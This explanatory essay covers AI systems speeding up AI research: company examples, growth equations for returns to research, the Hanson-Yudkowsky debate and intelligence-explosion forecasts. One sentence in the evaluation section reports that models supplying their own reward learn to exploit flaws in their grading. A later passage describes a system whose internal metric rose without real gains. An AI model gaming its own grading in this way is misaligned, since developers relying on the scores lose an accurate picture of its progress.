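# AI as both a tool and a subject of research, and the feedback loop this creates

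## How AI is developed and where AI helps to develop it

AI is a product of research and increasingly a tool for it. Companies that build large AI models use their existing models to write software, run experiments and prepare training data for the next ones. This automation of AI research, which also includes choosing experiments, creates a feedback loop because better AI makes AI research more productive, which in turn produces better AI. Researchers disagree about how strong the loop is, and in particular about whether it could keep AI progress accelerating by itself or will give only a limited boost.

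Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a small version of the loop. Anthropic tests each new release of its model Claude by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup over the starting code. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Although the small model is not a successor to Claude, building a successor also involves making training code faster, and Claude already writes most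 of the code that Anthropic's engineers accept into their codebase.

### From idea to finished model

Work on a new large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts with ideas about what to change from the last one. Researchers turn the ideas into code and try them on small models, because a full-size run costs too much to repeat. They collect and clean data, commit to a long final training run, and then evaluate the resulting model. The stages overlap, and a team repeats the early ones many times before reaching the last.

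*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. It divides the work of developing AI between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI helped mostly with the engineers' work.

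In one Anthropic project, Claude-powered agents (models that use tools in a loop without a person prompting each step) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings, and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

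Choosing research questions is harder to delegate to AI than answering them. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a benchmark that shows one reason people still make these judgments. It contains 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from submissions to a leading machine-learning conference and labeled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models rated the proposals too optimistically to be used alone as a first filter.

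AI can do nearly all the work of coding, from writing a program to running it and fixing what fails. At Anthropic, code is now written faster than people can review it, so an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

**Small experiments.** Agents can launch runs, watch them and find out why they stop. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Agents cannot supply experimental compute,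 the computing power used to test ideas.

AI both filters and generates training data. Toner and colleagues report that companies use language models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data and to grade answers that people once had to grade. One workshop participant from a leading AI company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a built-in score. That was far more than he could have built himself. Models also write training text. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out many lines of reasoning, the training program keeps the ones that end in the right answer, and the model trains on those before the next round.

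**Final training.** Most of the choices are fixed by this point, so much of what AI can add is in improving the software and hardware used for training. In AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, language models propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator scores each version. It found faster routines for multiplying matrices, better scheduling for Google's data centers and simpler circuits for its AI chips. Chen and colleagues consider this the clearest existing example of compounding gains from using AI's output to develop AI.

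**Evaluation.** Models grade other models' answers and help to build the tests. Automating this work is risky because developers use the scores to decide which changes to keep. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and degrades elsewhere; models that supply their own reward learn to exploit flaws in their own grading.

### The inputs to progress

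Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) name three sources of improvement in AI systems: more computing power, more data and better algorithms. Better algorithms come from research, whether done by humans or AI. The blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance directly speeds up only this research. It does not by itself give a company more chips or data.

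Economists and forecasters usually summarize AI development with two quantities. Training compute, *T*, is the computing power used in the final training of a model. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises as a given capability requires less training compute, so halving the requirement doubles *A*. A cleaner dataset that lets a model reach the same level with less compute therefore counts as a gain in *A*. The product *A* × *T* is called effective compute. A company can get a more capable model by buying more chips or by using them better, and in this accounting doubling *T* has the same effect as doubling *A*.

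In a hypothetical example, a company quadruples its training compute in a year while its researchers cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, triples, so effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12 times. If AI assistance doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, *A* grows ninefold in the year and effective compute grows 4 × 9 = 36 times. That is about 5.2 doublings instead of 3.6, so overall progress is about 44% faster although algorithmic progress is twice as fast. For overall progress to be twice as fast with the same growth in training compute, *A* would have to grow 36-fold in the year, which requires algorithmic progress at about 3.3 times its original pace. The research work itself would probably have to speed up by more than that, as Linch argues, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and all experiments share the same limited computing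 power.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, uses work on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate how much capability each doubling of effective compute adds. The estimate implies about 4.5 points per doubling, so the two years in the example would add roughly 16 and 23 points. It assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which the paper lists as a weakness. If some improvements help only in very large models, *A* has no single value, and small experiments will give misleading estimates of those improvements.

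The same paper gives a compact expression for how AI enters as a researcher. The number of effective AI researchers is

$$N = K C^{\gamma}$$

where *K* is the computing power spent on running AI models, *C* is their capability, and the exponent γ sets how much a more capable model counts for as a researcher. A company can raise *N* by running more copies or by having better ones. A higher *N* adds to research effort, which raises *A*, which raises *C*, and *C* feeds back into *N* without anybody having been hired. Two of the economists work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and in a note on the paper they call one link the most uncertain: how far an increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress.

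### Degrees of feedback

AI contributed to its own development well before it could write software. In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a small neural network to act as an optimizer, the rule that adjusts another network's weights during training. People had previously designed optimizers by hand. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training. It found a method for four-by-four matrices in binary arithmetic that uses 47 multiplications, while the best method known before used 49. Each of these systems improved a single component that people had chosen. Coding agents, which Anthropic's staff began to use heavily in 2025, can work on almost any part of AI development that consists of software.

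Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, proposed a classification in 2015 that captures some of this difference. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, the lowest level is a program that alters its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. The standard example is automated search for better network designs, and the 2016 optimizer seems to belong at this level too. Strong self-improvement makes the system better at improving itself. According to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached that level.

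Anthropic divides the feedback loop into stages by how much of the work people still do. Until 2023, its staff wrote everything themselves. They then began copying snippets from chatbots. Later, agents edited whole files, and by 2026 agents ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, "closing the loop", agents build and train models themselves. Anthropic gives no date for this stage.

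The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues separates these two questions, sorting 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 first by what each paper's system improves.

| What the system improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behavior in use | Revising its answers, or rewriting its own tools and instructions | 393 |
| Its weights, through training | Learning from reasoning that it generated | 340 |
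| The evaluator that defines "better" | Training a more reliable checker of answers | 318 |
| The research process | Proposing and running AI experiments | 139 |
| None (theory, limits and safety) | Conditions under which self-improvement can continue | 60 |

The second question is who checks the improvement. A person may review every change, or an automatic signal, such as a test suite, may select changes while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the papers describe automatic selection with human oversight. The count is weaker evidence about the leading companies, whose practice is visible only as far as they publish it, and the proportions partly reflect the search terms used to find the papers.

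A-Evolve-Training has been described as the published system closest to a closed loop. For several weeks it ran the whole post-training of a mid-sized language model, the phase that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from raw text. It proposed changes to data and methods, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of about 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal metric was rising while external performance was not improving, and it began to penalize candidates with high internal scores. People set the objective and the range of changes it could try.

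Whether any of this counts as "recursive self-improvement" depends on the definition, and METR's researchers found three in use. The first, used by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, covers any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The October 2026 survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* is nearly as permissive. It requires the system to take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and use the revised version from then on. The second definition, which METR attributes to Nathan Lambert, requires feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The third, used by Favaro and Clark and by AISI, covers only full automation, in which AI develops its successor without needing humans.

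Recursive self-improvement has been under way since at least 2016 by the first definition, but has not begun by the last. Some writers mix the two. Linch defines the term as "autonomous runaway AI research acceleration" and in the same sentence says the world is in its early-to-middle stages, when people still choose the research directions. The nine economists avoid using it as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps getting faster even if human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

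Full autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. AI could do every task in AI research and still advance at a steady pace if each round of improvement had to wait for a new data center. Progress might also accelerate at a company where people only chose the problems, provided that choosing them took little of the total time.

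## Whether earlier technologies improved themselves in the same way

People used tools to make better tools long before AI. A lathe cuts screws and shafts for the next lathe, and a careful machinist can make the second machine more precise than the first. Programmers often write a compiler, which turns human-readable code into processor instructions, in the language it translates, so each version translates the next. Engineers design new computer chips on computers that run on older ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* attributes feedback loops to most technologies.

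The economist Robin Hanson described this pattern in general terms in a 2008 blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.) Hanson says one type of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. A chain of aid can lead back to the first tool, forming a cycle. When the cycle is short and the aid is strong, all the tools in it improve together unusually fast. Hanson thinks that, historically, these spurts have usually ended quickly, and that at most three have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

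Yudkowsky argues that most of them run out because the gains do not compound. A programmer can run an optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster, on the compiler's own code. The compiler might then run 50% faster, but it still applies the same optimizations, so a second pass gains nothing. Yudkowsky compares this to somebody who earns $100,000 a year, buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Their income rises once and then stays flat. For it to grow exponentially, they would have to keep reinvesting the payments in more bonds.

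### Computers that design computers

Chips are a stronger example than the compiler because their feedback loop repeated. For decades, each generation of chips gave engineers faster computers for designing the next. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. If faster computers had kept speeding up chip research, the doubling time should have shrunk. Instead it stayed about the same, and even that took a huge expansion of research.

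Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, put the increase at more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their method is to split growth into two factors:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

Chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, the larger workforce would have doubled chip density about every six weeks.

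In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of these "researchers" by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers. Depending on which spending they counted, research effort across the industry rose between 8-fold and 26-fold from 1971 to 2014. They put the rise at 347-fold for Intel alone, but that mostly reflects the company's growth, since it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

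Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the work, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. It argues that chips had become about 32 million times as dense by its count, so it is no surprise that the next doubling takes more people. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", since a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. But the dispute over AI is about whether the growth *rate* will rise, so the percentage gain per researcher is the right measure.

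A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that the chip loop could have sustained Moore's Law without being especially strong. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and research effort grew by about 14% with each doubling (10% and 16% on the lowest and highest industry-wide estimates). If each doubling had itself supplied that extra 14%, on top of whatever help computers already gave, the industry could have kept Moore's Law going with its 1971 workforce. Anything above 14% would have shortened the doubling time.

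In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that faster computers speed up chip research only slightly. He imagined Intel's engineers either limited to computers from 1998 or given machines from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed without the knowledge of how the machines were made. He guessed that a doubling time of 18 months would become 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second. Ten years of chip progress would then speed up chip research by about 6%, which is less than 1% per doubling. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never worked at Intel.

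A reader of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the post that contains the test, disagreed. The reader wrote that simulating a chip design takes a lot of computing power, and that better simulation had made the latest manufacturing generations possible. If that is right, engineers with 1998 machines might have been stuck, but machines from 2018 wouldn't necessarily have sped them up much. An engineer may need a good enough simulation to finish a design and still gain little from one that runs ten times faster.

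The loop was weak mainly because computers did not supply the scarce labor. They did the arithmetic and checked the layouts, but people had to think of new transistor structures and manufacturing processes and work out why a batch had failed. Better chips did not increase the supply of these people, so companies had to hire more of them at rising cost. The loop's generation time, the time for one trip around it, was also long because the industry had to build or refit a factory before anyone could use an improved design.

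Research productivity has fallen outside the chip industry too. Bloom and colleagues found it falling by about 5% a year in crop yields, and falling in more than 85% of the firms they examined. New fields have not made up for these declines. In the United States as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Computers spread into almost every kind of research during that period, but whatever help they gave was not enough to stop the decline.

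### What AI adds

People who think AI is different usually point out that AI can do the research itself. Another of Yudkowsky's thought experiments shows why this could matter so much. Suppose that Intel's engineers are software running on Intel's own chips, along with the factories' robots and everyone else in the economy. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take nine calendar months, and the 18 months of work after that take four and a half. Continued forever, this would fit endless doublings into three years, which is physically impossible, so the assumptions have to fail at some point. Until they do, each doubling of chip speed adds 100% to research effort, far above the 14% that the real industry needed. This difference comes from the source of the labor, since the science of chips is the same in both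 cases.

Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast, and Hanson called it "extremely stark", without elements that even the simplest growth models include. It also assumes that the factories speed up along with the engineers, who would otherwise soon spend most of their time waiting.

Earlier tools also supplied research labor, but only for some tasks. People whose job title was "computer" once did calculations, and programmers used to translate their work into machine instructions by hand. When machines took over such a task, people moved to the remaining ones, which then limited how fast research could go. AI that writes nearly all of a company's code while people choose the research questions still fits this pattern. The change is substantial because AI does so much of the work, but it is a difference of degree. It becomes a difference in kind if people have no essential tasks left, or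 if the remaining tasks take almost no time.

Copying, the second supposed novelty, is not new for software in general. A chip company can install its design program on a thousand machines as easily as on one, but nobody could copy a trained researcher. *What if we could automate invention?*, an essay on the economics of innovation, explores the consequences with a simple model. A civilization advances in steps, each a tenfold increase in the energy it uses, and each step takes twice as many inventors as the last. The human population grows by 0.7% a year regardless of the inventors' progress, so it takes about a century to double. Robot inventors, by contrast, are produced by the economy, and the model assumes that each step allows ten times as many of them. Ten times the inventors on a problem twice as hard finish in a fifth of the time, so if one step takes a century, the next takes 20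 years. This result depends entirely on the tenfold assumption, since the pace would stay constant if each step only doubled the number of robots.

Bloom and colleagues weight researchers by pay because a growing field may have to hire less talented people. Copies of a model avoid this problem, since the thousandth is as good as the first. But Bloom and colleagues also note that doubling the number of researchers may yield less than double the ideas, because people duplicate each other's work. Copies of a single model could well duplicate more, since they share its habits and blind spots. The ability to copy skilled labor is still a difference in kind from earlier tools. It makes researchers cheaper and faster to add, though each copy needs computing power to run.

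Some earlier technologies also helped many tasks at once, as one improvement to an AI is claimed to do for research. A faster processor speeds up every program that runs on it, and electric power helped nearly every industry. A better model arguably goes further, because a single release can be better at reading papers, writing code and diagnosing failures without anyone building a separate tool for each. Hanson doubts that such gains spread very far, and compared intelligence to an economy of many industries in a conversation that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote up. Google's software advances gave it a large lead in its own industry but little advantage elsewhere, and an insight that improves an AI in one area might be just as confined.

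Current models partly support this objection, since they are much better at coding than at judging research proposals. But the objection is stronger against an AI that outcompetes the whole economy than against faster AI research. The feedback loop only requires models to get better at the tasks involved in building models, and many of those are programming. This is a difference of degree, and its size depends on how unevenly the models improve.

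### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where improvement comes from

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where improvements would come from, as well as how fast they would happen. Hanson expected improvements to come from many companies and users across the economy, each building on the others' work. Yudkowsky thought that one system could improve its own design and leave everyone else behind.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and on-screen text editing, years ahead of nearly everyone. It seemed as likely as any small group to pull far ahead of the rest of the world by using self-improving tools, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its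 tools had not made it dramatically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argues that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community.

Yudkowsky argued instead that Engelbart's loop left out the hard part of the work. Cutting and pasting on a screen is much easier than retyping a page, but a writer's main labor is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If a tool that seems to promise 20% more productivity helps with only a tenth of the real work, the gain is 2%. Engelbart also depended on outsiders for most of his progress, including his hardware. If a group produces 1% of the advances it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky therefore expected runaway improvement only from a system that did most of the relevant work itself.

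The two explanations are compatible, and both apply to AI companies now. These companies use their models for much of the work of building models, which Engelbart could never do with a mouse and a text editor. They also buy their chips from other firms.

On another point, events have favored Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that AI projects would share little because systems with different designs could not use each other's learned knowledge. Hanson replied that AI would need much accumulated content, and that loners starting from scratch rarely beat groups that share standards. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and rival companies build them in broadly similar ways.

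Hanson has remained skeptical. *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) puts the probability of the "foom" scenario at much less than 1%, because the scenario combines too many unlikely assumptions. It requires a new and far faster method of self-improvement that works across a wide range of tasks, and it requires the AI to become an independent agent whose goals change radically along the way. The estimate covers all of these together, so it doesn't show how likely Hanson thinks it is that AI will merely speed up AI research. Many companies that copy each other's improvements could also accelerate as a group without any one of them pulling ahead.

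In a comment during the 2008 debate, Hanson pointed out that factors can encourage one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky later framed the problem in similar terms. A 2013 post, *New report*, identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a system gets from putting its thinking into better hardware and better minds. Chip designers had a working feedback loop for more than 40 years, but it was too weak to shorten the doubling time by itself. Whether AI research turns out differently depends on how much research effort a better model adds, compared with how much more effort the next improvement takes.

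## The case that AI-driven research will accelerate itself

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that AI would take over its own improvement. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than any person could. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits, but he didn't guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them.

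The explosion doesn't follow from these premises alone. They imply that each machine can design a better one, but they don't determine how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, which designs one that is 5% better again, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good says, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Even if the gains stayed the same size, each could take longer to find than the last. An explosion requires the machines to get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

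### An equation for the feedback loop

The modern version of the argument includes this rising difficulty explicitly. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research advances technology. For AI research, it reads

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises. *L* is research effort (here only labor, not computing power for experiments), and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

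The exponent λ reflects crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed team would raise *A* by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of *A*.

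So a fixed team slows down whenever β is above zero. To keep *A* doubling at regular intervals, research effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{\beta/\lambda}$ with each doubling. Put the other way round, each doubling of research effort pays for λ/β doublings of *A*. This ratio is the returns to research:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

The equivalent figure for chips is about 5, since each doubling of chip density took about 14% more research effort. Companies had to hire people to supply that extra effort.

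The argument about AI changes where *L* comes from. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, *C*, for running them. If doubling *A* halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the developer can run twice as many of them, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{p}, \qquad p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

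(Ord writes *r* for the exponent *p*, not for the returns to research.) The exponent now contains λ because better algorithms add researchers, and it still contains −β because the next improvement is harder to find. If λ and β are equal, the two effects cancel and *A* doubles at regular intervals. If λ is larger than β, *r* and *p* are both above 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last.

More exactly, each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

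| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 2 | 0.5 |
| Exponent, *p* | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Growth in research effort needed to keep the same pace | 1.4-fold per doubling of *A* | 4-fold per doubling of *A* |
| Growth in research effort that AI supplies | 2-fold per doubling of *A* | 2-fold per doubling of *A* |
| Successive doubling times, in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |

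With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the first doubling of *A* provides twice as many AI researchers, who together work twice as fast. The next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work, so they finish it in 8.5 months. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is a finite-time singularity. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, twice as many AI researchers get only 1.4 times as much done, and the next doubling takes twice as much work. Progress never stops, but a 16-fold improvement takes more than seven years, compared with about two and a half in the first case.

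Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field expects *A* to become infinite. Exponential growth often describes the start of a process that later levels off, and the accelerating case could likewise fit well for a while before some limit takes over. If that limit is many times the starting level, the equation would still describe the most important part of the process. But Ord thinks growth toward a singularity is harder to achieve than the equation suggests, partly because each trip around the loop takes time.

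The equation may be too cautious in another respect, because in it, AI systems doing research can become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but never smarter. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more effective.

### The forerunners in economics

The idea that AI could supply research labor predates today's models. Ray Solomonoff used it in 1985, and Hans Moravec used it around 2000 in equations for AI that speeds up Moore's Law. In economics, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) takes a similar step. It treats AI as the latest form of automation, a process that began more than 200 years ago, and works out what happens when automation reaches research.

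In one model by Aghion and colleagues, machines replace people in every research task. New ideas raise economic output, some of that output goes into more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If β is below 1, output becomes infinite in finite time, which they call a Type II growth explosion. The model has no crowding (λ is 1), so this condition is the same as *r* being above 1. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date. This happens in their models when machines take over the production of goods while ideas keep improving at a steady rate.

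An explosion may not require full automation. If machines can make up for a shortage of people, automating a large part of the work is enough. If they can't, any task that only people can do eventually limits how fast output can grow. In one example where they can, machines do half of the tasks in producing goods and half in producing ideas, and output still explodes provided that ideas raise it strongly enough. Jones, the economist who wrote the 1995 model, later marked a step in the published proof as wrong. He credited the economist Philip Trammell with a correct proof and linked to an "elegant" one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

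Aghion and colleagues did not predict an explosion, partly because ideas may get harder to find too quickly. They give two reasons this could happen. The first is that as knowledge grows, a person takes longer to learn it. AI might avoid this problem, since it could absorb far more of what people already know. The second is that researchers find the easy ideas first. AI may be better at fishing, they write, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Because AI might avoid the first problem, β could be lower for AI than it was for people, though by how much is a guess.

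### Acceleration through software alone

A feedback loop that runs through the whole economy could be slow, because people or robots have to build the machines. Better software can spread much faster, since a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) therefore ask what would happen if AI took over every task in AI research and the stock of chips then stopped growing.

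The argument starts with the number of AI researchers that could work at once. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can afterward run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the number of copies was probably in the hundreds of thousands in early 2025, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. They guess that with that many AI researchers, AI software might double in efficiency every one or two months instead of about every six.

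This assumes that each copy does about as much as a top researcher. The first AI that can do every task might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson don't think this would last long, because the cost of running a model at a given level of capability has been falling quickly. The same chips would soon do the work of many more people.

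After this initial speedup, the returns to research determine whether progress keeps getting faster. Eth and Davidson assume that the first doubling takes a month and ignore crowding. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in the second case, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. By their very rough estimate, software and hardware together were producing yearly gains in the same range when they wrote. Progress could therefore be fast just after AI took over the research, even if it did not accelerate.

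One guess, based on historical data, is that *r* has been between about 1 and 4, and that a fixed stock of chips would reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

The argument relies on *A* rising in step with the number of AI researchers, which is not quite guaranteed. *A* concerns the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. The two have sometimes improved together. Eth and Davidson report that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every 16 months and running efficiency about every 15. But an advance that lets a smaller language model do the same job reduces the computing power for training more than for running. A model half the size needs about half as much computing power to run and a quarter as much to train, because it also needs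 about half as much training data.

If every advance were of this kind, each doubling of *A* would increase the number of AI researchers by only about 41%, and *r* would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. Developers could compensate by using the savings on training to build larger and more capable models. Eth and Davidson think this could more than make up the difference, but their evidence on the value of greater capability is mostly anecdotal.

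Software improvement also has a limit, since a fixed set of chips can do only so much even with the best possible program. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that the first AI able to do all the research would be close to this limit. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶. If a person can become an expert with about a hundredth of the computing power, training methods ought to have a lot of room for improvement. The comparison is loose because estimates of the brain's computing power are rough, and counting from birth leaves out whatever evolution had already built in.

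Long training runs are a further obstacle, since a new model can't help with research until it exists. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shortening the next run. If the first run takes two months and each run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months, or into 20 months if each takes nine-tenths as long. Shorter runs leave less of the gain for improving the model, so the loop has to be strong enough to support both. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it, but consider the question open.

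Their overall estimate is a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating. They were reluctant to publish a number because they worried readers would become too attached to it. The estimate assumes that AI has already taken over all of AI research, that the stock of chips stays constant and that nobody intervenes to slow progress, so it is not the probability that an intelligence explosion will happen. The chance could be higher if developers kept adding chips, and lower if some research tasks remained too hard for AI.

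People well beyond those who built the models now take the argument seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) judges the existing evidence to be consistent with an explosion driven by software alone, in which years of progress would take months or less. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Using central estimates of *r* from past AI research, which are above 1, the paper calculates that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their reasoning.

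Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be one of the first kinds of work that AI takes over. Nearly all of it happens on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. AI companies also know the work well, have plenty of data on how they do it, and have a strong commercial reason to automate it.

Chan and colleagues illustrate how much extra labor could matter by asking what would happen if AI companies had only a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked ten times more slowly. Progress would probably slow dramatically, because many good ideas would go untried. This shows that research labor matters, but not that ten times as much labor would speed up progress by a similar amount. A company with ten times as many researchers might run out of computing power to test their ideas.

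Their comparison with the growth of the scientific workforce is more convincing. They estimate that once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the AI workforce 100-fold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Even if research gets harder for AI as quickly as it did for people, it could still speed up because the AI workforce would grow so much faster.

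### Chips and revenue

Developers will probably keep buying chips when AI starts to do their research. AI could help design better chips and manufacture more of them, and revenue from better AI could pay for both. Computing power that a developer buys with this revenue is part of the feedback loop, so it doesn't count as an outside input under the definition of self-sustaining acceleration.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an essay from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, gives rough odds that each part of the loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The odds are probably highest for production because it can expand without new ideas. A second factory with the same equipment can make as many chips as the first, but a second research team may find the easy ideas already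 taken. However, production is slow to expand, so it may take the longest to accelerate.

In the growth equation, a growing supply of chips could offset the slowdown in software research. In the earlier case with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, doublings took 12, 17 and 24 months. If each doubling of *A* also brought in enough revenue for the developer to double its computing power, it would yield four times as many AI researchers instead of twice as many, just enough to keep the doubling time at 12 months. If computing power tripled with each doubling of *A*, the number of AI researchers would grow sixfold and the doubling times would shrink, to 12, 9.8 and 8 months. Software research would then be accelerating with an *r* of only 0.5, even though the research would be just as hard as before.

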